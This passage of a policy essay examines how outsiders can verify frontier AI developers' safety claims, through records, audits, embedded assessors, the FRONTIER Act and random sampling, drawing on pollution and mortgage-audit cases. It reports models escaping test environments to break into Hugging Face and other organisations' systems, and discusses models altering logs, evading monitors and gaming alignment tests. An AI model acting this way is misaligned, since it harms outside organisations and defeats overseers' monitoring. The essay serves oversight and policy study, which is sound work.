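| "the model" | Hashes of the weights that staff tested and of those the company released | Whether different instructions or tools would change its behaviour |
| "was tested" | A numbered list of runs, the raw logs and the computing bill | Whether the tests were hard enough to reveal a danger |
| "in a sealed environment" | Network settings, the passwords and tools available to the model, and a log of outgoing traffic | Whether the seal had a flaw that nobody noticed |
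| "under constant monitoring" | The monitor's start and stop times, its alerts, and notes on who answered them | Whether the monitor would have recognised a dangerous action |

Suppose a developer claims "constant" monitoring, but its logs cover 240 hours of tests and the monitoring software ran for only 236 of them. The claim is false, even if nothing happened in the other four hours. If the cloud company billed for 300 hours on the same machines, the developer also has to explain the other 60. It might have used them to set up the machines, or to run a test that went badly and is missing from the logs. Without the records, a reader would have no reason to ask about either gap.

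The network evidence is less conclusive. Network settings show what the environment was supposed to block, but a capable model might find a way around them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had also been in a test environment. A log of outgoing traffic is better evidence, though it covers only the connections it was set up to record. It is more reliable if the cloud company recorded it outside the model's reach, because a model that gained control of the test machines could alter logs stored there.

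Monitoring records have a similar limit. They can show that software scanned every command and that an engineer answered each alert within five minutes. But a disguised attack that the software missed would raise no alert, so the file would look the same as if the model had behaved well. To measure how often the monitor misses attacks, someone would have to stage them and count how many it catches.

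Even if all four claims are true, they describe how the developer ran the tests, not what the tests found. A model could fail every test in a perfectly sealed and monitored environment. The developer could also have run its most worrying tests on other machines, which complete records from the machines it documented would not reveal.

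## Third-party audits

Records are useful only if somebody outside the company reads them and can ask for the ones that are missing. In a third-party audit, an outside body does this, using information that the public cannot see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide the job into two parts. The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and also judges its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. (Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain work if audits became common.)

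Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to interview staff and see how models work internally, how the developer trains them, how it allocates its computing power and how its managers make decisions. Most outside evaluators have had much less access. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out, they have typically tested models through an API, a connection for sending a model instructions and reading its answers. An evaluator with an API can test whether a model will help write a computer virus, but can't find out whether anyone at the company monitors the copies of it that write the company's own code.

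The auditor's report should give the scope of the audit, the conclusions and the reasons for them. The company's board and sometimes a regulator would receive the full text, and the public would receive a summary or a redacted version. The report should also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds. If an auditor approves a model in March and the developer connects it to the open internet in April, the conclusion should lapse until someone reviews the model again.

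### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who reads only what the developer provides has to take a lot on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much an audit relies on that trust.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit covers | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much of the information the developer supplies | Mainly one AI system | Yes, it matches the best practice of early 2026 |
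| 2 | Less of what the developer states, because the auditor sees more non-public information | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions still | The full range of systems, processes and risks | No |
| 4 | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | The same full range | No |

Suppose a developer claims that it tested its most capable model for a month and found no dangerous abilities. In a level 1 audit, the auditor might test the model for two weeks and read the developer's account of its own tests. The auditor would have to trust that this was the most capable model and that the account left nothing out. At level 2, the auditor might also read meeting minutes, question engineers and check how much computing time the tests took. If the minutes mentioned a stronger model, the auditor could ask about it, but would still have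 to trust that the minutes were genuine and complete.

A determined developer could exploit that trust by keeping the stronger model on machines that appear in no record, telling the few staff involved to stay quiet, and showing the auditor a consistent set of files. Asking for more files would not help if the developer writes all of them. Level 3 would leave fewer openings. An auditor could rule out a deception large enough to matter only at level 4, because no important conclusion would then depend on the developer's honesty.

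Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now. To rule out a hidden model, the auditor would need to know what every large group of the developer's chips was doing, using equipment that the developer could not tamper with. The auditor would also have to confirm that the tested model was the one in use, without making a copy of the weights that someone could steal. These checks would have to be continuous, because the developer might start a secret project after the auditors left. The paper calls for research and early pilots to make such audits possible.

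Today's audits can catch carelessness, exaggeration and clumsy lies, but might miss a well-organised fraud. Similar audits could still have caught much of the false mortgage data, such as the second loans that a lender had on file but investors never saw.

### Hired auditors and licensed verifiers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act lost their audit clauses before they became law. Illinois's SB 315 does require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, would require audits nationwide. If Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce it.

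The bill sets two kinds of check, which apply to developers based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. The largest developers would face both.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who checks | An auditor the developer hires | Also a verifier licensed by the government |
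| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

The auditor could have access to all the records, systems and staff that the audit reasonably required. To protect secrets, the developer could require the auditor to read documents on site without taking notes. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted version.

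This audit would mainly check whether a developer had kept the promises in its framework. A developer with a vague framework would pass easily, so the audit could encourage vagueness. To limit this, the bill directs an Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including the risk from models used only inside the company. Under the bill, the risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion, but it might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. The verifier would have to tell these two cases apart, and the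 absence of past disasters would be little help.

At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see the finished report first and bargain over it. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether those fixes were enough. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report it within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

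A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified lacked acceptable safeguards. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers would therefore have an incentive to report faults in writing.

The threat would work only if somebody discovered the failure. A lenient verifier could collect fees for years as long as a developer with poor safeguards avoided an accident. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment at any time to test a verifier's findings, and would need to use that power for the threat to be credible. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary, since a single claim could bankrupt a small organisation. But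 this much protection means a careless verifier would have little to fear apart from losing its licence.

### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors work in the developer's offices, with access similar to an employee's. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, did the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the attacks uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

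METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026 the chief executives of both companies promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. The company encourages its risk staff to talk to the METR team as colleagues.

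*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the terms for publication. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

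An early example of such redactions is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed the redactions, listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

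Readers of such a report have to take METR's word for the conclusion instead of Anthropic's. METR has at least shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

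Transluce will have six weeks to study how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff, chooses which tests and models they see, and decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It may examine at least one internal model, but it cannot publish results about unreleased models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

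Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes an unusual condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a test had gone badly, Apollo would have to find the test record or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

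Goodfire's role is less like an audit, because it will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He welcomes the pilot as a whole, since OpenAI chose to run it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends going further than either company has. Assessors would be present continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and receive whatever they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason for refusing. Unresolved concerns would go to the board, and the most serious ones would go to a government body if the company failed to act. That last step matters because an embedded assessor cannot make a developer fix anything.

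### Tests by the government before release

Governments can restrict access to AI models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

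A government tester does not depend on the developer's fees and can enforce its findings. But in November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the administration's framework works. Without published criteria or results, a customer cannot tell whether a released model passed a demanding test, an easy one or none.

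Testing just before release also comes too late for some dangers. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test environment, so a government that examined only models awaiting release could miss a similar accident. An embedded assessor or a licensed verifier might prevent one.

The table compares the arrangements on the points that most affect how far to trust the result.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
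|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor, FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | All records, systems and staff reasonably needed | The developer publishes a redacted report |
| Licensed verifier, FRONTIER Act | The developer, among licence holders | Presumably the developer, under rules still to be written | The same, with continuing monitoring | The developer publishes a redacted report; the government can review the cuts |
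| Embedded assessors at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic pays one of them, Accenture, directly | For METR, close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Selected models and records for six weeks | Transluce publishes, but not on internal models; OpenAI can request redactions |
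| US government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Models up to 30 days before release | The government |

In every arrangement except government testing, the developer chooses who checks it.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether that matters comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit that included measurements of their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire a different one the next year.

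The researchers randomly put 233 plants under new rules for two years and left another 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant no longer paid them.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

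Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent engineers measured the plants' emissions and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Similarly, many house valuations in the mortgage boom exactly matched the price the buyer had agreed to pay.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

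Plants under the new rules also polluted less. At the end of the experiment, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical difference between plants. The plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Both groups faced the same legal limits, so better information was enough to change how plants behaved.

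The experiment cannot show which of the changes had the largest effect, because every plant under the new rules received all of them. An auditor with a guaranteed fee might still have invented readings to save work if nobody had repeated any of them. Repeat measurements alone might not have been enough if honest auditors had kept losing clients.

### Independence from the developer

The rating agencies of the 2000s worked under something like Gujarat's old rules, because the banks chose and paid them. This arrangement can put strong pressure on an auditor to please its client. Suppose an audit firm earns $8 million a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report makes the developer 25 percentage points more likely to drop the firm at once, the firm loses an average of $10 million in fees by issuing it. If auditors were assigned at random and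 paid centrally, the firm would lose no fees by issuing the same report.

The FRONTIER Act contains only part of the Gujarat package. It would bar a hired auditor's fee from depending on the result and let the government order repeat assessments of the largest developers. But a developer could still replace an auditor it disliked, so the audit firm in the example could lose $10 million by being honest. Congress could fix this by having the Commerce Department assign licensed verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers.

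*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it has other business with the company it will evaluate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such financial ties, and want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

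An evaluator that refuses payment can still have conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI but hopes for broader access in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. A developer might not invite back an evaluator known for harsh reports. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR could not meet the legal standard of independence for financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will.

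METR criticized the February risk report, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. The objection that embedded evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot send its examiners home. Giving the evaluators a legal right of access would make the comparison much closer.

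### Objections and replies

There are too few qualified auditors. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its first embedded assessment involved a single employee. If a law demanded hundreds of audits next year, unqualified firms would probably fill the gap. But few companies are large enough to need the most demanding audits, so a few dozen good teams might be enough. The FRONTIER Act would give supply time to grow, because companies would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the government had licensed one with room for a client. Verifiers could also subcontract specialised work, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity.

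A shortage of auditors also affects their independence. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because the regulator had many auditors to choose from. If only two organisations can assess a frontier model, the government may hesitate to revoke either one's licence, and both organisations will know that. The FRONTIER Act calls for a yearly report to Congress on the number and independence of verifiers.

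Developers also worry about protecting their secrets. An assessor working beside engineers will learn things that competitors would pay for, and a stolen copy of a model's weights could be dangerous in itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests supervising assessors, limiting what they can take away and keeping them apart from unrelated work. It also argues that inspecting sensitive systems on the developer's premises is safer than sending them out. Financial auditors already handle secrets that could move share prices, so the problem has workable solutions.

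Even an auditor who sees everything may be unable to show the public why its conclusion is right when the evidence is secret, as with METR's November report. A second auditor with the same access could check the first one's reasoning without publishing any secrets. The repeat measurements in Gujarat provided a similar check on auditors' work.

Audits can also become box-ticking. An auditor with a fixed checklist may confirm that a company held its safety meeting and signed the form, without asking whether anyone at the meeting understood the risk. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and want auditors to choose their own methods and widen an investigation when something looks wrong. But two auditors could then reach different verdicts on the same company, and a developer free to choose its auditor would prefer the lenient one, which is another reason for someone other than the developer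 to assign auditors.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that financial auditors have settled rules for what counts as income, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra considers outside verification valuable, but fears that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the state of the field.

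The unsettled science limits what an audit can establish, but many important claims do not depend on it. An auditor can find out whether a developer ran the tests it described, left out bad results or released a model over the objections of its safety staff. On the harder question of whether the model is safe, the auditor can set out the evidence and its weaknesses instead of issuing a pass. Cotra wants more of that evidence made public so that researchers can debate it and develop standards for future auditors.

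The last common objection is cost. A developer right at the FRONTIER Act's top spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI. A permanent team of assessors costing $10 million a year would add 0.3%. The developer's engineers would also have to explain their systems and answer questions, and their time may cost more than the assessors do. A delayed release could cost more still. Continuous assessment would reduce delays, because the assessors would already know the systems when a new model was ready.

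Careful developers can also benefit from paying for an audit. In Akerlof's used-car market, owners of good cars cannot prove their quality to buyers. A trusted audit would give careful developers that proof, and customers could then treat a refusal to be audited as a bad sign. But a careless developer that could pick a lenient auditor would get an equally good result, so careful developers would gain from stricter rules on who chooses the auditor.

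## Sampling checks

Even an auditor with full access to a developer's records can't read all of them, as METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. In a sampling check, the auditor closely examines a random sample of the records and uses the results to judge the rest.

### How many records to read

Suppose a share d of a developer's records is bad. One record drawn at random is good with probability 1 − d, and n records drawn at random are all good with probability (1 − d)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad record is therefore

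1 − (1 − d)^n.

If 5% of the records are bad, an auditor who reads 59 of them has a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad one. If only 1% are bad, the auditor has to read 299 for the same chance.

| Share of records that are bad | Chance of drawing one with 59 records | Chance with 299 records | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | over 99.9% | 59 |
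| 1% | 45% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 2,995 |

The total number of records hardly matters. A random 299 reveal about as much about two million records as about 20,000, so sampling is especially cheap for a developer with a lot of records. (If the list is short, the chance is slightly better than the formula gives, because the auditor never draws the same record twice.)

A clean sample doesn't prove that every record is good. If an auditor reads 59 records and finds nothing wrong, the share of bad ones is probably below 5%, but it could easily be 1%.

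### Detection, estimation and deterrence

One bad record shows that something went wrong, but an auditor needs a larger sample to estimate how often. If 10 of 100 records are bad, the true error rate probably lies between about 4% and 16%. Quadrupling the sample halves the width of that range, so if 40 of 400 records are bad, the true rate probably lies between about 7% and 13%.

An estimate also requires a random sample. An auditor who picks the records that look most suspicious will find more faults per hour, but can't estimate how common faults are in the rest. Both methods are useful as long as the auditor reports their results separately.

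Deterrence depends on the chance of detection the developer expects before the sample is drawn. This chance, p in the inequality g > pF, now depends on how many records the developer falsifies. Suppose it has 20,000 test transcripts, knows that an auditor will read 299 at random, and could gain $20 million by making a model look safer. If it has to alter 200 transcripts to do so, the auditor has a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them, and a fine of just over $21 million removes the incentive. If altering one transcript is enough, the chance falls to 1.5% and the fine has to exceed $1.3 billion. A small random sample can therefore deter widespread falsification but does little to deter a developer that needs to alter only one transcript.

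The developer must also know that a check is likely, but not which records the auditor will draw. In the Danish tax experiment, the threat of an audit alone made people report more income.

### What banks did with Clayton's samples

Clayton Holdings, a Connecticut company, was one of the outside firms that checked samples of loans for banks before the crisis. It compared loan files with the lender's rules and any extra limits the bank had set. Clayton recorded whether each loan met the rules, broke them but had a compensating strength, or failed.

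The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress created to investigate the crisis, published the results in *All In*, a chapter of its final report. Clayton rejected 28% of the loans it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007, and the banks accepted 39% of the rejected loans anyway. The share accepted ranged from 29% at Goldman Sachs and Washington Mutual to 51% at JP Morgan. In total, 255,802 of 911,000 loans failed the review, and the banks accepted more than 100,000 of those, according to Credit Slips' *They Really Did Know the Loans Were Bad* (2010).

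Most loans were never reviewed. Suppose a bank was buying 10,000 loans and Clayton read a random 1,000 of them. At the average rates, 280 would fail, and the bank would accept about 110 of these and send back 170. The bank would buy the other 9,000 unread, including about 2,520 faulty ones. The review would have removed 170 of 2,800 faulty loans, or 6%.

The FCIC assumed, as this example does, that unread loans probably had many of the same faults at the same rate. This is reasonable only if the samples were random. Beal (2010), in *Testimony of Vicki Beal*, told the commission on Clayton's behalf that banks chose the samples, generally 10% to 20% of a pool, and usually did not tell Clayton how. Some banks deliberately picked the riskiest loans, so the failure rate among their unread loans was probably below 28%.

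Beal also warned against treating every rejected loan as bad. Some had missed a limit only narrowly, and some banks had set stricter limits than the lender's, which led to more rejections and more waivers. But Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, told the FCIC that banks often accepted rejected loans to keep the lender from taking its business to a competitor.

Lenders could also resubmit loans that banks had rejected. Fremont, a subprime lender, kept putting a rejected loan into new pools until buyers had rejected it three times. If the next buyer read a random 10% of its pool, the loan had a 90% chance of going unread.

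Clayton earned a standard fee for each loan it reviewed, whatever it found, so it had some of the independence that auditors gained in the Gujarat experiment. But its reports belonged to the banks, and Beal knew of none that had reached investors or rating agencies. Johnson said he had offered the data to the agencies, which called it "great" but did not want it. He presumed they feared having to give lower ratings and losing business.

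### A random sample in court

A lawsuit over seven pools of mortgages shows how much more a random sample can reveal. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid about $2.05 billion for securities backed by these pools, which Nomura assembled. Nomura and another bank, RBS, handled the sales. The sale documents stated that the loans "were originated generally in accordance with the underwriting criteria". The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, sued over that statement.

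The securities were backed by seven groups of loans, containing 15,806 mortgages in total. The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Fed. Hous. Fin. Agency v. Nomura Holding Am., Inc* (2017), describes how FHFA's experts sampled them. They sorted each group into four bands by credit score and drew 25 loans at random from each band. This gave them about 100 loans from each of six groups. They used 131 from the seventh, for a total of 723. They then compared each sample with its full group on eleven measures to confirm that it was representative.

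Robert Hunter, a mortgage credit consultant, compared each loan's file with the lender's rules at the time. He concluded that about 66% of the loans broke those rules in ways that made them riskier. The banks hired their own expert to dispute this. But in the trial ruling, *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc*, Cote (2015) observes that the banks attacked FHFA's evidence and did not try to prove that the sale documents were true.

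Judge Denise Cote reviewed the disputed loans and found a lower defect rate than Hunter had. SDNY Blog's *After Bench Trial Judge Cote Rules for FHFA in Case Against Nomura* quotes her finding that at least 45% to 59% of the loans were defective, depending on the group. The court ordered the banks to pay about $806 million in exchange for the securities, and the Second Circuit upheld the judgment in September 2017. FHFA had brought fifteen similar cases in the same court, and all of them settled, for a total of more than $20 billion.

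With about 100 loans per group, the margin of error was roughly ten percentage points either way. That was precise enough for the court's question, because the loans did not "generally" follow the rules whether 35% or 55% were defective. A larger sample would have reduced the margin but not settled the disagreement between Hunter and the judge over what counted as a serious defect.

The banks had read far more loans before the sale and learned less.

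| | Nomura's check before the sale | FHFA's check for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Loans read | About 40% | Under 5% |
| How they were chosen | Where Nomura sampled, mostly by a program that picked the riskiest | At random within bands of credit scores |
| Who could change a grade | Nomura, which had about 40% of failing grades on loans from its larger purchases raised | The judge, after hearing both sides' experts |
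| Result | Nomura rejected 15.2% on average | At least 45% of loans in each group were defective |

Because a sample of the riskiest loans should contain more defects than a random one, Nomura's choice of loans can't explain why its reviews found far fewer defects than FHFA's. Its reviewers must have been more lenient, or its staff too willing to overrule them. RBS did its own check on two of the pools. When outside reviewers failed 33 loans in one sample, RBS overrode 30 of those grades within 66 minutes.

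Courts do not always accept a sample as proof. *The Rise and Fall of Statistical Sampling in RMBS Cases* (2018), by Orrick, a law firm that represented RBS in the appeal, describes growing scepticism of sampling. In one case, investors wanted to use a single sample from hundreds of mortgage trusts, and the Second Circuit noted that they could cite no earlier case in which such a sample had proved liability for each trust. In *Homeward Residential, Inc. v. Sand Canyon Corporation*, Keenan (2017) refused to allow sampling because the contracts required proof loan by loan. An AI law that relies on sampling should therefore require a separate sample for each model and state in advance that the error rate counts as evidence.

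### A sampling check for an AI developer

A frontier developer releases too few models for a regulator to learn much by sampling releases. But each release generates thousands of smaller records that an outsider could sample.

| Record | What the outsider does | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcript | Grades it without seeing the developer's grade, and repeats some of the tests | The developer graded a dangerous answer as safe |
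| Monitoring alert | Reads what the model did and how staff responded | Staff closed a serious alert without investigating |
| Access record | Asks who approved the access and why | An AI agent could reach the model's weights without approval |
| Safeguard decision | Compares it with the safety framework and the evidence at the time | Managers waived a safeguard that the framework required |

The check could have five steps:

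1. The outsider and the developer agree in writing what counts as a record, what counts as a fault and what will happen if faults are common.
2. The developer numbers every record and sends the regulator a hash of the full list, which fixes the list before the draw.
3. The outsider draws the sample with a random number that did not exist when the developer submitted the list, such as the next day's lottery result.
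4. The outsider re-reads or re-runs each item, on the developer's premises if the material is sensitive. A second reader repeats some of the work, as engineers repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat.
5. The outsider publishes the size of the sample, the error rate and its margin of error, and later reports what the developer did about the faults.

Suppose testing a release produces 20,000 transcripts. Reading 299 of them at 20 minutes each would take about 100 hours, which even a small team could manage. If 12 have the wrong grade, the error rate in the sample is 4% and the true rate is probably between 2% and 7%, so about 400 to 1,400 of the developer's grades are likely to be wrong.

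The direction of the errors could also help show their cause. If the developer's staff were just careless, some mistakes should make the model look safer and others more dangerous. If both kinds were equally likely, all 12 would make it look safer by chance only once in 4,096 times. A regulator who saw that pattern should suspect biased grading instructions or deliberate misrepresentation, and ask for the instructions.

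An outsider who repeats a developer's test may get a different answer, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. A single different answer would not show that the developer had invented its result. The outsider would have to run each test several times and compare how often the model behaved dangerously against the developer's result.

Parts of this check could fit into arrangements that already exist or that researchers have proposed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists AI agents' logs among the documents that assessors could examine, and recommends that assessors check whether staff properly review alerts from monitoring systems. It also describes unannounced assessments, timed by the assessor, as one option. Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring between periodic audits, extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and a body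 that oversees auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Such a body could re-read a random part of each auditor's sample.

Unannounced visits would complement the sampling of old records. A developer that has already submitted a hash can't alter last month's transcripts undetected, but if it knows when an inspector is coming, it can make sure that attentive staff are on duty. An inspector who arrives without warning on a random night is more likely to see how long staff normally take to answer an alert.

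### Records missing from the list

An auditor can sample only the records on the list it draws from. During its first assessment at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting made the company's systems misclassify the activity of internal AI agents and become much less likely to monitor it. A random sample of alerts could not have revealed this, because unmonitored activity produces no alerts. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had to ask for a more complete set of transcripts than the company first gave them, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

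The auditor can look for gaps in the developer's records by starting from a list that someone other than the developer keeps. For example, it could draw 59 random machine-hours from a cloud company's bill and ask the developer to show what the machines were doing in each. If the developer had no records for 5% of its machine-hours, the auditor would have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. The method would still miss machines that are not on the bill.

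### Rare faults with severe consequences

Random sampling works poorly when a few faults matter more than all the rest. Anthropic disclosed three incidents that it had not noticed at first. In these, models in cybersecurity tests reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

If three such runs were hidden among 100,000, a random sample of 299 would have less than a 1% chance of including any. The auditor would have to read about 63,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A better method would be to search every log for connections to outside addresses and read all the runs that made one. Such a search finds only the kinds of danger the auditor thought to look for, so it should supplement the random sample, which may turn up something unexpected.

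### Reviewers who miss the same faults

The formula works only if the auditor recognises a bad record. Clayton compared loans with the lender's rules but did not check whether the information in the file was authentic, so a loan with a forged payslip could get the best grade. Similarly, an outsider who uses the developer's grading instructions may repeat the developer's mistakes, such as counting a warning followed by a dangerous answer as a refusal. Using the developer's own AI model to read the transcripts carries the same risk.

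A regulator could estimate what share of faults a reviewer misses by secretly adding transcripts with known faults to the sample. If the reviewer catches 14 of 20, it probably misses about 30% of similar faults, so a measured error rate of 4% suggests a true rate of nearly 6%. The test cannot measure how often the reviewer misses faults that the regulator also fails to recognise.

### Results that nobody has to act on

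In August 2006, an audit re-examined 109 loans that Nomura's outside reviewers had passed. It concluded that seven should have failed and another 29 had too little documentation to be graded. The Second Circuit found no evidence that Nomura changed its review process afterwards, although four of the seven deals in the case had not yet closed. At New Century, quality-assurance staff reported severe errors in the loans they audited. A senior executive recommended leaving their results out of the tools the company used to track its loans, and the company later dissolved their department, according to the FCIC.

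An AI developer could ignore a sampling check in the same way unless the rules require a response. The rules could, for instance, require the developer to correct every fault the auditor finds, and the auditor to draw another 299 records if the error rate exceeds 1%. If the second sample's error rate also exceeded 1%, the developer would have to re-grade every transcript and correct its system card before releasing the model more widely. The second draw should be automatic. Some of Nomura's agreements with lenders let it ask to review more loans, but it never did so for the mortgages in the FHFA case.

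## Penalties for false statements

The sale contract also protected investors who bought mortgages without reading the files. In it, the seller promised that the loans were as described and agreed to buy back any that were not. In principle, this made self-attestation fairly safe, because a seller that expected to have to buy back misdescribed loans would check its statements before making them.

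### Why buy-back promises failed

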